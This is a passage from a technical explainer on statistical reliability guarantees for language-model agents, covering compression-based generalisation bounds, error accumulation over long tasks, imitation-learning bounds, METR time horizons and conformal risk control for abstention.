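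Even 46.8% is a weak result for that much data. If the researchers had kept 160 comments out of the search, Hoeffding's inequality would have given an upper bound only about 8.5 points above the error rate on those comments.

### From documents to tokens

The standard loss for a language model is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the token that came next, measured in bits per token. Guessing uniformly among the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, gives a loss of 15.62 bits, so any bound above that is vacuous. The loss has no upper limit, because a model can give the next token a probability close to zero. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues therefore mix a small share α of uniform guessing into the predictions, which caps the loss at log₂(V/α) for a vocabulary of V tokens. They also treat whole documents as the data points, because neighbouring tokens depend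 on each other.

Extreme compression is necessary because there are far fewer documents than tokens. The researchers trained GPT-2 small, which has 124 million weights, in a restricted form called *SubLoRA*. The weights start from random values that anyone can regenerate from a seed. Training can change a weight matrix only by adding the product of two narrow matrices. A fixed random projection computes the entries of these narrow matrices from a single vector of 5,000 to 200,000 numbers. The researchers then round each number to one of at most 17 levels, and need to encode only the rounded vector and a few settings.

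This produced the first non-vacuous bound for a language model, an expected loss of at most 12.12 bits per token on a new document. However, the compressed model often writes ungrammatical text. Ordinary GPT-2 small has a loss of 4.35 bits on held-out text, but its bound is 70.76 bits.

In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) count each token as a data point, even though tokens depend on one another. At each position, they subtract the loss on the actual next token from the expected loss given the preceding text. Given that text, the difference is zero on average, so the running sum of these differences is a *martingale*, like a gambler's winnings in a fair game. Azuma's inequality bounds how far a martingale is likely to move from its starting value, as Hoeffding's inequality does for sums of independent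 draws. The union bound over models then applies as before, with n as the number of tokens.

With so many data points, rounding the weights of a finished model compresses it enough. The researchers used published versions of Meta's Llama 2 with 2 bits per weight and a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens. In the table, *top-1 error* is the share of positions where the model's most probable token is wrong.

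| Compressed model | What the bound covers | Loss bound (bits per token) | Uniform guessing | Top-1 error bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small, SubLoRA | New documents | 12.12 | 15.62 | 96.4% |
| GPT-2 small, rounded | New next tokens in known contexts | 7.61 | 15.62 | 74.8% |
| Llama 2 7B, 2-bit | New next tokens in known contexts | 4.28 | 14.97 | 47.5% |
| Llama 2 70B, 2-bit | New next tokens in known contexts | 6.39 | 14.97 | 58.3% |

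The largest model does not have the best bound, because the effect of its size outweighs its better fit to the data. At two bits per weight, its 70 billion weights add about 20 points to its top-1 error bound, compared with about 6 points for the 7-billion-weight model.

Counting tokens also narrows the claim, because the token-level result keeps every context in the dataset fixed and bounds the average loss if the next token were drawn again. It does not cover new contexts. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues reply that most contexts have many plausible continuations, so a model could not do well just by memorising the observed ones. They also report a 97.9% correlation between an estimate of this quantity and accuracy on other tasks, but the correlation comes from only four sizes of GPT-2, and larger versions tend to be better at almost everything. The quantity fits some uses well, such as antibody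 design, where biologists propose changes to known sequences. The bound on the error in predicting the next amino acid was as low as 19.4%.

### Larger models and shorter codes

A *compute-optimal* model achieves the lowest loss for a given amount of computation. It has about 20 training tokens per weight, whatever its size, so if each weight takes a fixed number of bits, the model's bits per training token stay constant. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless proves bounds that improve with size. Its inequality accounts for how much the loss varies, which reduces the largest term in the margin from the order of √B to the order of B, where B is the number of bits per training token times ln 2. This makes the margin smaller because B is well below 1.

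In the typical example, with 3 bits per weight, the bound adds a margin of about 1.8 nats per token (a nat is 1.44 bits) to a training loss of about 2 nats. Uniform guessing has a loss of about 11 nats. The bound improves with model size because larger models' losses vary less and rounding affects them less. The two largest terms in the margin shrink only if the number of bits per weight does.

Counting the bits used to store a model's weights can greatly overstate how much the model has learned. A billion-weight model trained on a handful of cases contains little information, but its rounded weights still take billions of bits to store. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) encodes the course of training instead. A student model generates candidate training samples, and a teacher model, typically trained on real data, selects among them so that the chosen samples follow the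 teacher's distribution. Anyone with the student's starting point and the random seed can regenerate the candidates, so the code only needs to record the selections. The code length for each step is roughly KL(teacher‖student), which is small when the two models' distributions are similar.

For compute-optimal models this takes about one bit per weight. The resulting bounds for billion-weight models are better than 4-bit rounding could give even if rounding did not harm the model, and they tighten as models grow. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) counts the internal features that a model uses rather than counting its weights. Its bound for Google's Gemma-2B is 13.60 bits per token, compared with 17.97 for random guessing.

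All the compression bounds apply to the compressed copy, which may behave differently from the original. This matters little if the developer deploys the copy, which is realistic for rounded models but not for the SubLoRA version of GPT-2. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (Than and Phan, 2025) gives a bound for unaltered networks, based on how the training cases are spread over regions of the input space. For a large image classifier with a validation error of 20%, the bound on the error is 30%.

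However, their theorem places no restriction on how the model depends on its training data, and without one it cannot be true. A counterexample is a look-up table that labels its 1.2 million training images correctly and every other image wrongly. Its training error is zero and its true error is close to 100%, yet the formula can give it a bound below 50%. A valid bound has to account for this dependence or use data that the model has not seen.

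### From next-token loss to failed tasks

Next-token loss is a poor measure of whether an agent does its job. If the airline's agent books Saturday instead of Friday, it may get only one token wrong in a long episode, whereas confirming a correct booking in unexpected words raises the loss without harming the customer. If exactly one ten-token command would make the right booking, an agent with a loss of 4.28 bits per token, the best bound in the table, could produce that command as rarely as about once in eight trillion attempts.

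The loss also measures how well a model predicts existing text, whereas an agent continues from its own earlier actions, so its errors can add up. Fine-tuning for dialogue made the bounds for Llama 2 worse because the chat versions are worse at predicting ordinary text, though an airline would still prefer a chat version for talking to customers. Finzi and colleagues suggest that bounding the quality of what models generate may be more relevant.

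The compression argument works for any loss between 0 and 1, such as a loss of 1 if a task failed and 0 if it succeeded. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues used it for two yes-or-no classification tasks. In one, GPT-2 classified sentences as grammatically acceptable or not, and the upper bound on its error rate was 38.9%. This is better than the 50% expected from random guessing but worse than the roughly 30% from always answering "acceptable", since about 70% of the sentences are acceptable. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) applies such bounds to models that grade outputs, where the loss compares the model's verdict with a label.

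Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) extend the argument to whole episodes in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They trained Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with four billion weights, on tasks whose results a program can check. In one domain, the model acts as a simple agent. It receives a question about a database, can query the database for up to five turns, and succeeds if its final query returns the same result as a reference query.

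They save bits mainly by treating the original model as given, so they only have to encode the changes to it. They first train a teacher model without tight limits on its size, then train a student model to imitate it by adjusting only 3,984 numbers, which they round to five levels. The code for these changes takes between 3,426 and 7,987 bits, and the students keep 84–97% of their teachers' accuracy.

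A language model also chooses its tokens at random, which the basic proof does not allow for. The researchers represent this randomness as noise drawn independently of the model. If the environment is deterministic, or its randomness can be represented the same way, the episode is a fixed function of the task, the noise and the model, so Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound apply to entire episodes.

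With 2.5 million database questions, the formula gives a lower bound on accuracy about 6 points below the measured accuracy. With 456,000 mathematics problems, the gap is about 11 points. Across four domains (databases, mathematics, programming and general knowledge), the lower bound is 9 to 51 points above the original model's measured accuracy.

These bounds cover task failure, but only for tasks from the training distribution and only for a small model that fine-tuning changes very little. An ordinary fine-tuning method, with many more trainable parameters, gave vacuous bounds. The theorem does not cover live tools whose behaviour changes over time. The proof also requires that the original model was not trained on the same cases. Most of the datasets were public before Qwen3.5 appeared in February 2026, so its earlier training may have included some of them, in which case the guarantee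 would not strictly hold.

A held-out test is also much more informative for the same effort. Zhu, Alur and Kang measured each student's accuracy on 4,096 training tasks. If they had kept that many tasks out of training and tested on them, the margin would have been about 2 points. This would not have required compression, and it would also have worked for the more accurate teacher. Suppose a developer fine-tunes the airline's agent on 40,000 logged requests and the changes take 3,426 bits. The margin from the training data is then about 17 points, while setting aside 4,000 of the requests as a test reduces it to 2.

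The difference is even larger for rare failures. If no training episode fails, the union bound changes the rule of three from 3/n to about (3 + 0.69 · C)/n, where C is the number of bits. Certifying a failure rate of at most one in 10,000 would then take about 24 million failure-free training episodes, compared with 30,000 in a held-out test. Training-data bounds are therefore more useful for explaining why large models generalise than for certifying an agent that its developer can test.

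## From the error of one step to the error of a whole task

An agent takes many steps in each episode, so counting mistakes per step yields far more data than counting failed episodes. To use those data, a developer has to convert the error rate per step into an error rate for the whole task. The simplest method assumes that every step fails independently with the same probability ε and that a single mistake ruins the task. An episode of H steps then succeeds with probability (1 − ε)^H. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right completes 100 steps only 37% of the time, and to complete them 90% of the time it needs an error rate of about 0.1% per step. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% increases the number of steps the agent has an even chance of completing from 69 to 693.

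The calculation doesn't require the steps to be independent. By the chain rule of probability, the chance of an episode without mistakes is a product with one factor per step, the probability that the step succeeds given that all earlier ones did. If there are 100 steps and each factor is 99%, the product is 37%. But developers usually measure the share of all steps that fail, including steps that follow an earlier mistake. If a developer knows only that each of the 100 steps fails in 1% of episodes, the success rate could be anywhere from 0% to 99%. It is 99% if all the mistakes fall in the same 1% of episodes, and 0% if every episode contains exactly one mistake.

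Real agents probably deviate from the simple model. Tasks differ in difficulty, which changes the success rate even when the average error rate stays the same. If half of the tasks never cause a mistake and the other half have an error rate of 2% per step, the average error rate is 1%, but the success rate over 100 steps is 57%. Agents can also repair mistakes. With an error rate of 1% per step, an agent that notices and undoes 90% of its mistakes completes a 100-step task about 90% of the time. A developer can get a similar effect by repeating each step and taking a vote. Some mistakes also make later ones more likely, which is a particular concern for agents that learned by imitation.

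### Why imitators drift

*Behaviour cloning* trains a policy to predict which action an expert took in each recorded situation. The records cover only situations the expert reached, so after a mistake the learner may face one for which its training gives little guidance. Ross and Bagnell showed in 2010 that if the learner disagrees with the expert on a share ε of the expert's steps, and the loss at each step is at most 1, the learner's total loss over a task of H steps can exceed the expert's by as much as ε · H².

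Suppose the airline trains its agent on records of an employee handling requests that take 100 steps each. The agent opens the wrong reservation at the first step in 10% of episodes, but with the right one open it copies the employee perfectly. Its error rate on the employee's records is therefore 10% at the first step and zero afterwards, an average of 0.1% per step. When the agent works alone, opening the wrong reservation wastes all 100 steps, because the employee never opened a wrong one and the records therefore don't show how to recover. The agent wastes an average of ten steps per episode, which is 0.001 · 100². If each mistake wasted only the step on which it occurred, the average would be 0.1 steps.

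The square comes from counting losses at every step. If the airline only asks whether the request failed, the loss in this example is 10%, or ε · H. The same holds for any expert who always acts the same way in the same situation. The learner behaves exactly like the expert until it first deviates, so by the union bound the probability of any deviation is at most ε · H. A deviation can lose at most the value of the whole episode, which is 1 if only success counts and H if every step counts.

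One remedy is to train on the learner's own mistakes. An algorithm called DAgger runs the learner, asks the expert what to do in each situation it reaches, and adds the answers to the training data. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, explain that DAgger's benefit depends on how much one wrong action adds to the total error if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the employee can close the wrong reservation in one step, the action adds about 1, and the total error grows in proportion to H instead of H². However, the airline needs an employee available to answer questions throughout training.

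### A bound on whole episodes

Foster and colleagues proved that plain behaviour cloning often achieves the same growth rate without the questions, provided it minimises the log loss, which is also the loss used to train language models on text. Their analysis compares whole episodes instead of single steps. Let P(o) be the probability that the expert produces episode o, meaning a complete sequence of situations and actions, and Q(o) the probability that the learner does. The *squared Hellinger distance* between them is

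D² = Σ (√P(o) − √Q(o))², summed over all possible episodes o.

D² is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 2 if they have no episode in common. If the expert always produces the same episode and the learner reproduces it 90% of the time, D² is 0.103, close to the learner's 10% chance of producing a different episode.

Let Π be the set of policies that training can choose from, |Π| their number, and n the number of recorded episodes. With probability at least 1 − δ, the policy with the lowest log loss satisfies

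D² ≤ 2 · ln(|Π|/δ) / n.

The number of steps does not appear. For a finite set of policies, the standard proof goes as follows.

1. Take any policy in Π and compute √(Q(o)/P(o)) for an episode recorded from the expert. Averaged over the expert's episodes, this ratio equals Σ √(P(o) · Q(o)), which is 1 − D²/2.
2. The n recorded episodes are independent, so the product of their ratios has an average of (1 − D²/2)^n, which is at most e^(−nD²/2). By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity reaches c times its average with probability at most 1/c. The product therefore reaches (|Π|/δ) · e^(−nD²/2) with probability at most δ/|Π|.
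3. By the union bound, with probability at least 1 − δ no policy in Π reaches its limit.
4. The policy with the lowest log loss gives the recorded actions the highest probability. If the expert's policy is itself in Π, the chosen policy gives them at least as much probability as the expert did, so its product is at least 1. (The environment's own probabilities are the same in P and Q and cancel.) Hence 1 is less than (|Π|/δ) · e^(−nD²/2), and solving for D² gives the bound.

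The distance also limits the loss in performance. Suppose the expert is deterministic and the total reward of an episode lies between 0 and R. The expert never produces an episode that contains a deviation, so P(o) is zero for these episodes, and their total contribution to D² equals the learner's probability of deviating. That probability is therefore at most D², and the learner's expected reward is at most R · D² below the expert's. Foster and colleagues state the result with a larger constant, as 4R · D².

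This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell's older analysis, which uses the data to bound the average error per step and then multiplies by H to cover the whole episode. With log loss the multiplication is unnecessary, because D² already limits the chance of a deviation anywhere in the episode. In the example of the wrong reservation, that chance is 10% however many steps follow.

The smallest set of changes that Zhu, Alur and Kang obtained when they fine-tuned a language model took 3,426 bits. If a developer can write down each policy in that many bits, ln |Π| is about 2,375. With a million recorded episodes and δ = 5%, D² is at most 0.0048. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, the agent's success rate is at most 1.9 percentage points below the employee's, whether a request takes 20 steps or 2,000. Without its constant factor, the older bound allows a gap of 24 points for 100 steps and guarantees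 nothing for 2,000.

Task length can still matter through R or |Π|. If the airline scores every step, R equals H. If the policy uses a separately learned rule for each step, ln |Π| grows in proportion to H. Language models apply the same weights at every step, so the middle column of the table applies to them.

| How the loss grows with H | Same rule at every step | Separate rule for each step |
| --- | --- | --- |
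| One score for the whole task | No growth | H |
| A score for every step | H | H² |

Foster and colleagues also proved that linear growth is the best possible when every step has a score and the rule is shared, even for algorithms that can question the expert. This is a worst-case result, and questioning the expert helps greatly in some of the problems they constructed. When the expert's behaviour is random, the loss shrinks more slowly, with 1/√n instead of 1/n, which gives a loss of roughly 5 points in the numerical example, ignoring constants. If every step also has a score, the number of recorded episodes needed can grow with H² again.

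Foster and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate other networks with the same architecture, which ensured that the expert's policy was in Π. They varied the length of the episodes and rescaled the rewards to keep the total fixed. The loss did not grow significantly with length for a simulated walking figure or an Atari game, but it did grow in a third task, where the learner had to close a sequence of open brackets in the right order. The researchers attribute this growth to the expert's network, which had to be more complex for longer sequences. Long tasks for language-model agents may well resemble the bracket task more than the walking task, since a longer request often contains more to understand as well as more to do.

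### Assumptions that language-model agents break

The assumption that the expert's policy belongs to Π is the hardest to defend. An airline employee may remember yesterday's call or overhear a colleague, and a policy whose only input is the transcript cannot reproduce actions that depend on such information. Adding more policies to Π does not supply the missing information, and it makes the bound much weaker. If Π contains every policy with a billion two-bit weights, ln |Π| is about 1.4 billion, and guaranteeing a loss below 10 points requires about 110 billion recorded episodes.

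If the expert is outside Π, the error can again depend on the length of the task. For behaviour cloning that minimises the share of wrong actions, Foster and colleagues give a bound in which the unavoidable mismatch per step is multiplied by R · H, and this bound is tight in general. For log loss, they prove a bound without H, but it uses a stricter measure of mismatch, the χ² divergence between whole episodes, which can grow quickly with length. If the steps are independent and each has a divergence of 0.01, the divergence over 100 steps is 1.7.

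The requirement that total reward be bounded is easy to meet when an episode either succeeds or fails, but it weakens the guarantee when a few failures are much worse than the rest. If deleting a customer database counts as 1,000 times worse than a failed booking, R has to be large enough to cover the deletion, and the bound on the expected loss becomes 1,000 times larger. The theorem also compares the agent only with the expert, so an agent that imitates an employee who mishandles 8% of requests may mishandle 8% as well. Many developers continue to train their agents by trial and error after imitation, and the theorem does not cover the resulting changes to the policy.

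### Time horizons

We can learn so little about current agents from the theorems that it helps to measure how often they complete long tasks. The best-known measurements are from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the *50% time horizon*, which is how long human experts take on tasks that an agent completes in half of its attempts. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the longest horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimates the horizon by fitting a logistic curve to the agent's success rate as a function of human time and finding where the curve crosses 50%.

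Many of METR's tasks have since become too easy for agents. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours). In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in November. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information, reports that the update adds much longer tasks and finds that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra complete tasks that take a human about a work week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

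These times measure difficulty, not the length of the agent's own episode. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete, partly because they take fewer actions. The human times are also uncertain. For the version of the task set released in January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

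The philosopher Toby Ord proposed in 2025 that a version of the independence model explains METR's results. In his model, an agent has a constant *hazard*, meaning that if it has not already failed, it has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time. It then succeeds on a task of length t with probability 2^(−t/T), where T is its 50% horizon. T is also called its half-life, because the success rate halves each time the task gets longer by T. This could happen if long tasks consist of many subtasks and failing any of them fails the whole task. An agent with a half-life of 12 hours would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of 3.9 hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about ten minutes.

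Such extrapolations to high reliability depend heavily on the choice of curve. A logistic curve with the same 12-hour horizon could put the 80% point at 2.4 hours, which noisy data may not distinguish from 3.9 hours. Its 99% point would then be three and a half minutes. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

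METR's own data contradict a constant hazard that is the same for every task of a given length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If the hazard were constant and the same for all of them, GPT-5 would succeed on each run with a probability of 40% to 63%, so it would pass all six runs on at most 7% of these tasks and fail all six on at most 5%. Its success evidently depends much more on the task than on chance during the run. A half-life could still describe the average over tasks, but the airline could not use it to predict how the agent will do on a particular type of request.

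Even the average does not fit well at every task length. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Under a constant hazard, an agent with a half-life of 30 minutes would succeed on 95% of two-minute tasks but only 50% of half-hour tasks. Their curve is close to linear outside this range, and it predicted held-out results better than METR's method. Ord himself noted that people's success rates on these tasks fall more slowly than a constant hazard implies, perhaps because people go back and correct their mistakes.

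Agents also correct mistakes, which the independence model leaves out because it treats the first mistake as final. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, together with better reasoning and tool use.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues studied the opposite effect in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). They gave language models a table that assigned a number to each word. At every turn the model received new words and had to add their numbers to a running total, so the task required no planning or outside knowledge. Accuracy per turn still fell as the task went on. To find out whether earlier mistakes were responsible, the researchers inserted wrong totals into the record of previous turns. The more wrong totals the record contained, the more mistakes the model made.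 Larger models were just as susceptible, but models that reason at length before they answer mostly were not. Larger models also completed many more turns, even when smaller ones were almost perfect on a single turn, which supports the basic arithmetic of long tasks.

### Steps that depend on each other

Fan, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Information Fidelity in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, try to bound the accumulation of errors without assuming that steps are independent. They consider agents that call tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting language models to data and software. After each call, they compare the response with the facts it should contain and compute a *distortion* between 0 and 1. One part of the distortion measures missing or wrong facts, and the other, whose share is set by a weight λ, measures how far the response is in meaning from the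 correct facts.

The total distortion after T calls cannot exceed T, since each call adds at most 1. Growth is therefore at most linear by definition, and the theorem concerns how far the total can rise above its expected value. Its main condition is that the influence of a response fades. If two runs are identical up to some call and then receive different responses, the difference between their later distortions must shrink by a factor β < 1 with every further call. (If a response can directly influence B later queries, the factor is β · B.) The researchers track the expected final total given everything seen so far. This expectation is a martingale, and because influence fades, one response can change it by at most 1 + C, where C = α/(1 − β) and α, at most 1, limits the initial size of the effect. Azuma's inequality then shows that, with probability at least 1 − η, the total exceeds its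 expected value by less than

(1 + C) · √(2T · ln(1/η)).

This grows with √T, so it is small compared with T for very long episodes. For ten calls at 95% confidence, however, it is at least 7.7 even when C is zero, and the total cannot exceed 10. If β = 0.7, as the researchers estimated, α = 1, and the average distortion is 0.5 per call, the theorem rules out the maximum total only after about 450 calls.

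The tests ran three open models with seven to eight billion weights for between 10 and 60 calls. After ten calls, the total distortion averaged 5.26 for Qwen2-7B and 4.92 for Llama-3-8B, with little variation between runs, and it kept growing by about 0.5 per call in longer runs. Total distortion stayed below the paper's upper limits, but the researchers calibrated these limits to their measurements instead of taking them from the theorem alone. The tools returned fixed, stored answers, and the test program set how often a query built on earlier ones. Fan and colleagues also report that raising λ from 0 to 1 reduces distortion by 80%. Since λ is part of the measure, raising it does not make the agent more accurate. The reduction mostly shows that the score for meaning is lower than the score for facts.

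An agent can be unreliable even if its total distortion grows steadily. An average distortion of 0.5 per call is large, and a single wrong date can ruin a booking while adding little to the total. Fan and colleagues also derive advice that is more useful than the numerical bound. They recommend that agents check their information against an authoritative source at regular intervals, about every nine calls for β = 0.7. After nine calls, a response has less than 5% of its original influence in their model.

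Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in the position paper *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, also point out that data from an agent's individual steps violate the independence that standard learning-theory bounds require, because each step of a language-model agent depends on what came before. They suggest martingale bounds, bounds for processes whose memory fades, and *e-processes*, which remain valid however often the developer looks at the results. They also propose a combination of safety checks in which separate layers examine an agent's plan, its surroundings and its physical movements, but nobody has yet extended these methods to that combination. They combine the layers with the chain rule, which uses conditional probabilities, because multiplying the layers' separate success rates would assume independence.

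An agent's randomness does not by itself undermine the usual assumptions, though Bensalem and colleagues also argue that it does, since the same instruction can lead to different plans. Even when the agent acts at random, whole episodes are independent and identically distributed if the agent does not change, the developer draws each request afresh, and no episode leaves anything behind that affects the next. The binomial bounds then hold for the number of failed episodes, even if the steps within an episode depend on each other. They do not hold for the number of failed steps, so 100 episodes of 20 steps each give the airline 100 independent observations, not 2,000.

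## Guaranteeing answers by letting the model abstain

A developer can lower an agent's error rate by letting it *abstain*, which means declining to answer or handing the case to a person. Deciding when it should abstain is hard because language models are often overconfident. A model that abstains when its stated confidence is below 90% may still get far more than 10% of its answers wrong. Conformal methods use a calibration set to find a threshold that works for the particular model. A poor model gets the same guarantee as a good one but has to abstain more often.

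### From ranks to prediction sets

Conformal prediction scores each case by how badly the right answer fits the model's prediction, such as one minus the probability that the model gave to that answer. Suppose a developer has computed this score for n calibration cases and a new case arrives. If all n + 1 cases are exchangeable and no scores are tied, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest. Each rank has probability 1/(n + 1), because n! of the (n + 1)! equally probable orders put the new case at that rank.

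The new score is therefore at most the k-th smallest calibration score with probability k/(n + 1). To make this probability at least 1 − α, Angelopoulos and Bates set k to (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The prediction set contains every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold, which is the k-th smallest calibration score, so it includes the right answer with probability at least 1 − α. With 19 calibration cases and α = 10%, k is 18 and the threshold is the second-largest calibration score. With fewer than nine cases at the same α, k exceeds n and the set must contain every possible answer.

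### Setting a threshold for abstention

A customer who asks whether a ticket is refundable wants one answer, not a set of possible answers. *Conformal risk control* extends conformal prediction to any loss between 0 and 1 that never increases as a setting becomes stricter. For abstention, the setting is a confidence threshold, and the loss is 1 if the model gives a wrong answer and 0 if it answers correctly or abstains. This loss meets the condition because raising the threshold can turn a wrong answer into an abstention, but cannot turn an abstention into a wrong answer.

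The algorithm has four steps.

1. Run the model on n labelled cases, and record its confidence in each answer and whether the answer is right.
2. For each possible threshold, count the wrong answers whose confidence reaches it. Call this number W.
3. Choose the lowest threshold at which (W + 1)/(n + 1) is at most α.
4. In use, answer only when the model's confidence reaches the threshold.

This small example has nine calibration cases, sorted by confidence, and a target of 20%. Each row shows the result of setting the threshold to that row's confidence.

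| Confidence | Answer | W | (W + 1)/(n + 1) | Error rate among answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.97 | right | 0 | 10% | 0% |
| 0.94 | wrong | 1 | 20% | 50% |
| 0.90 | right | 1 | 20% | 33% |
| 0.86 | right | 1 | 20% | 25% |
| 0.81 | wrong | 2 | 30% | 40% |
| 0.77 | right | 2 | 30% | 33% |
| 0.70 | wrong | 3 | 40% | 43% |
| 0.62 | right | 3 | 40% | 38% |
| 0.50 | wrong | 4 | 50% | 44% |

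The target allows one wrong answer, so the developer sets the threshold at 0.86. The model then answers four of the nine cases.

*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) gives a short proof that the expected loss on a new case is at most α. If the developer also knew the new case's label, they could choose the lowest threshold at which the average loss over all n + 1 cases is at most α. Since the cases are exchangeable, the new case's expected loss at this ideal threshold would also be at most α. The actual rule adds 1 to W, as if the model were certain to get the new case wrong, so its threshold also keeps the average over all n + 1 cases within α. The actual threshold is therefore at least as high as the ideal one. Since a higher threshold cannot increase the loss, the new case's expected loss at the actual threshold is also at most α.

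### The error rate among the answers given

This guarantee limits wrong answers as a share of all requests, and abstentions count as harmless. A model that answers one request in ten, always wrongly, would meet a 10% target. In the example, the chosen threshold meets the 20% target although one of the four answers is wrong. Customers who receive an answer would rather have a guarantee that limits wrong answers as a share of the answers given.

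Such a guarantee is harder to prove because lowering the threshold can raise or lower the error rate among answers. In the last column of the table, the rate rises with each wrong answer that a lower threshold lets in and falls with each right one. The last step of the proof then fails, since a higher threshold may give a higher error rate. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact counterexample to an earlier method, which picked the most permissive threshold that looked acceptable on the calibration data. This method can exceed its target even with independent draws from a single distribution.

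A safer procedure tests thresholds in a fixed order, from strictest to most lenient. At each threshold, the developer computes an upper bound on the error rate among answers, continues if the bound is at most α, and stops otherwise. The procedure can accept an unacceptable threshold only if the strictest unacceptable one passes, which happens with probability at most δ. The developer therefore doesn't need a union bound over all thresholds.

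Wang and colleagues instead start from a threshold the developer already knows is safe and calculate how far it can be lowered. Suppose the model answers 40% of cases at this threshold, with a 5% error rate, and the target is 10%. With 1,000 calibration cases, their formula lets the threshold drop past at most 20 more of them. Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, give up the finite-sample guarantee and control the error rate only in the limit of a large calibration set. With a 15% target, their error rates on two datasets averaged 14.3% and 13.8%, and the models answered 46.2% and 58.7% of the questions, 6 to 7 percentage points more than with a method based on Hoeffding's inequality.

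### The least a model must abstain

A developer can calculate in advance how much abstention a target requires. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, derives a floor that applies to every method. Let μ be the error rate when the model answers everything, and p the share of inputs that it answers under some abstention rule. If at most a share α of its answers are wrong, they contribute at most αp to μ. The other inputs contribute at most 1 − p, even if the model would have got them all wrong. So μ ≤ αp + (1 − p), which rearranges to

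1 − p ≥ (μ − α)/(1 − α).

If a model gets 24% of inputs wrong and the target error rate is 10%, it has to abstain on at least 15.6% of inputs. Out of 100 inputs with 24 errors, withholding 15 wrong answers leaves 9 wrong out of 85, or 10.6%. Withholding 16 leaves 8 wrong out of 84, or 9.5%. For the weaker guarantee about all requests, the minimum abstention rate by the same argument is μ − α, or 14%.

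To reach the floor, a model must abstain only on inputs it would get wrong. If its confidence is unrelated to whether it is right, the error rate among answers stays at 24% for every threshold, and the model has to abstain on everything. Real models lie between these extremes. In the original run of Kotte's study, a model with 14 billion weights got 34% of trivia questions wrong. With a 15% target, the floor is 22%, and the model abstained on 35% of questions. With a 10% target, the floor rises only to 27%, but the model abstained on 99%.

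### How often certification succeeds

Kotte tested six open models with 3 to 72 billion weights on eight datasets. In three datasets, the task is to extract the names of people, places and other entities from a text. Two contain factual questions, two contain multiple-choice questions, and in one the task is to extract data from a document as JSON, a structured format. For entities and JSON, the loss is one minus the F1 score, so both missed and invented items increase it. Combining the models and datasets with up to six measures of confidence and four targets between 5% and 20% gave 716 configurations. Kotte used 60% of the data for calibration and set δ to 10%.

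The study compared three bounds on the loss among answers: Hoeffding's, an empirical Bernstein bound that uses the observed variance, and one derived from a betting test.

| Bound | Certified, of 716 | With low variance, of 88 | With higher variance, of 628 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hoeffding | 51 (7.1%) | 47 | 4 |
| Bernstein | 72 (10.1%) | 65 | 7 |
| Betting | 80 (11.2%) | 72 | 8 |

No certified configuration exceeded its target on the test data. When Kotte repeated the study with five random splits, one configuration exceeded its target on one split. However, the guarantees were rarely available. Most certificates fall in the low-variance group, and JSON is the only dataset whose average variance is that low. The models' average loss on JSON was 3%, compared with 33% to 80% on the other datasets, where the floor requires a lot of abstention.

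Poor measures of confidence made this worse. The best general measure was the share of ten sampled answers that matched the model's main answer. On trivia questions, it ranked a right answer above a wrong one 82% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Two measures based on token probabilities scored at most 62% on any task except JSON.

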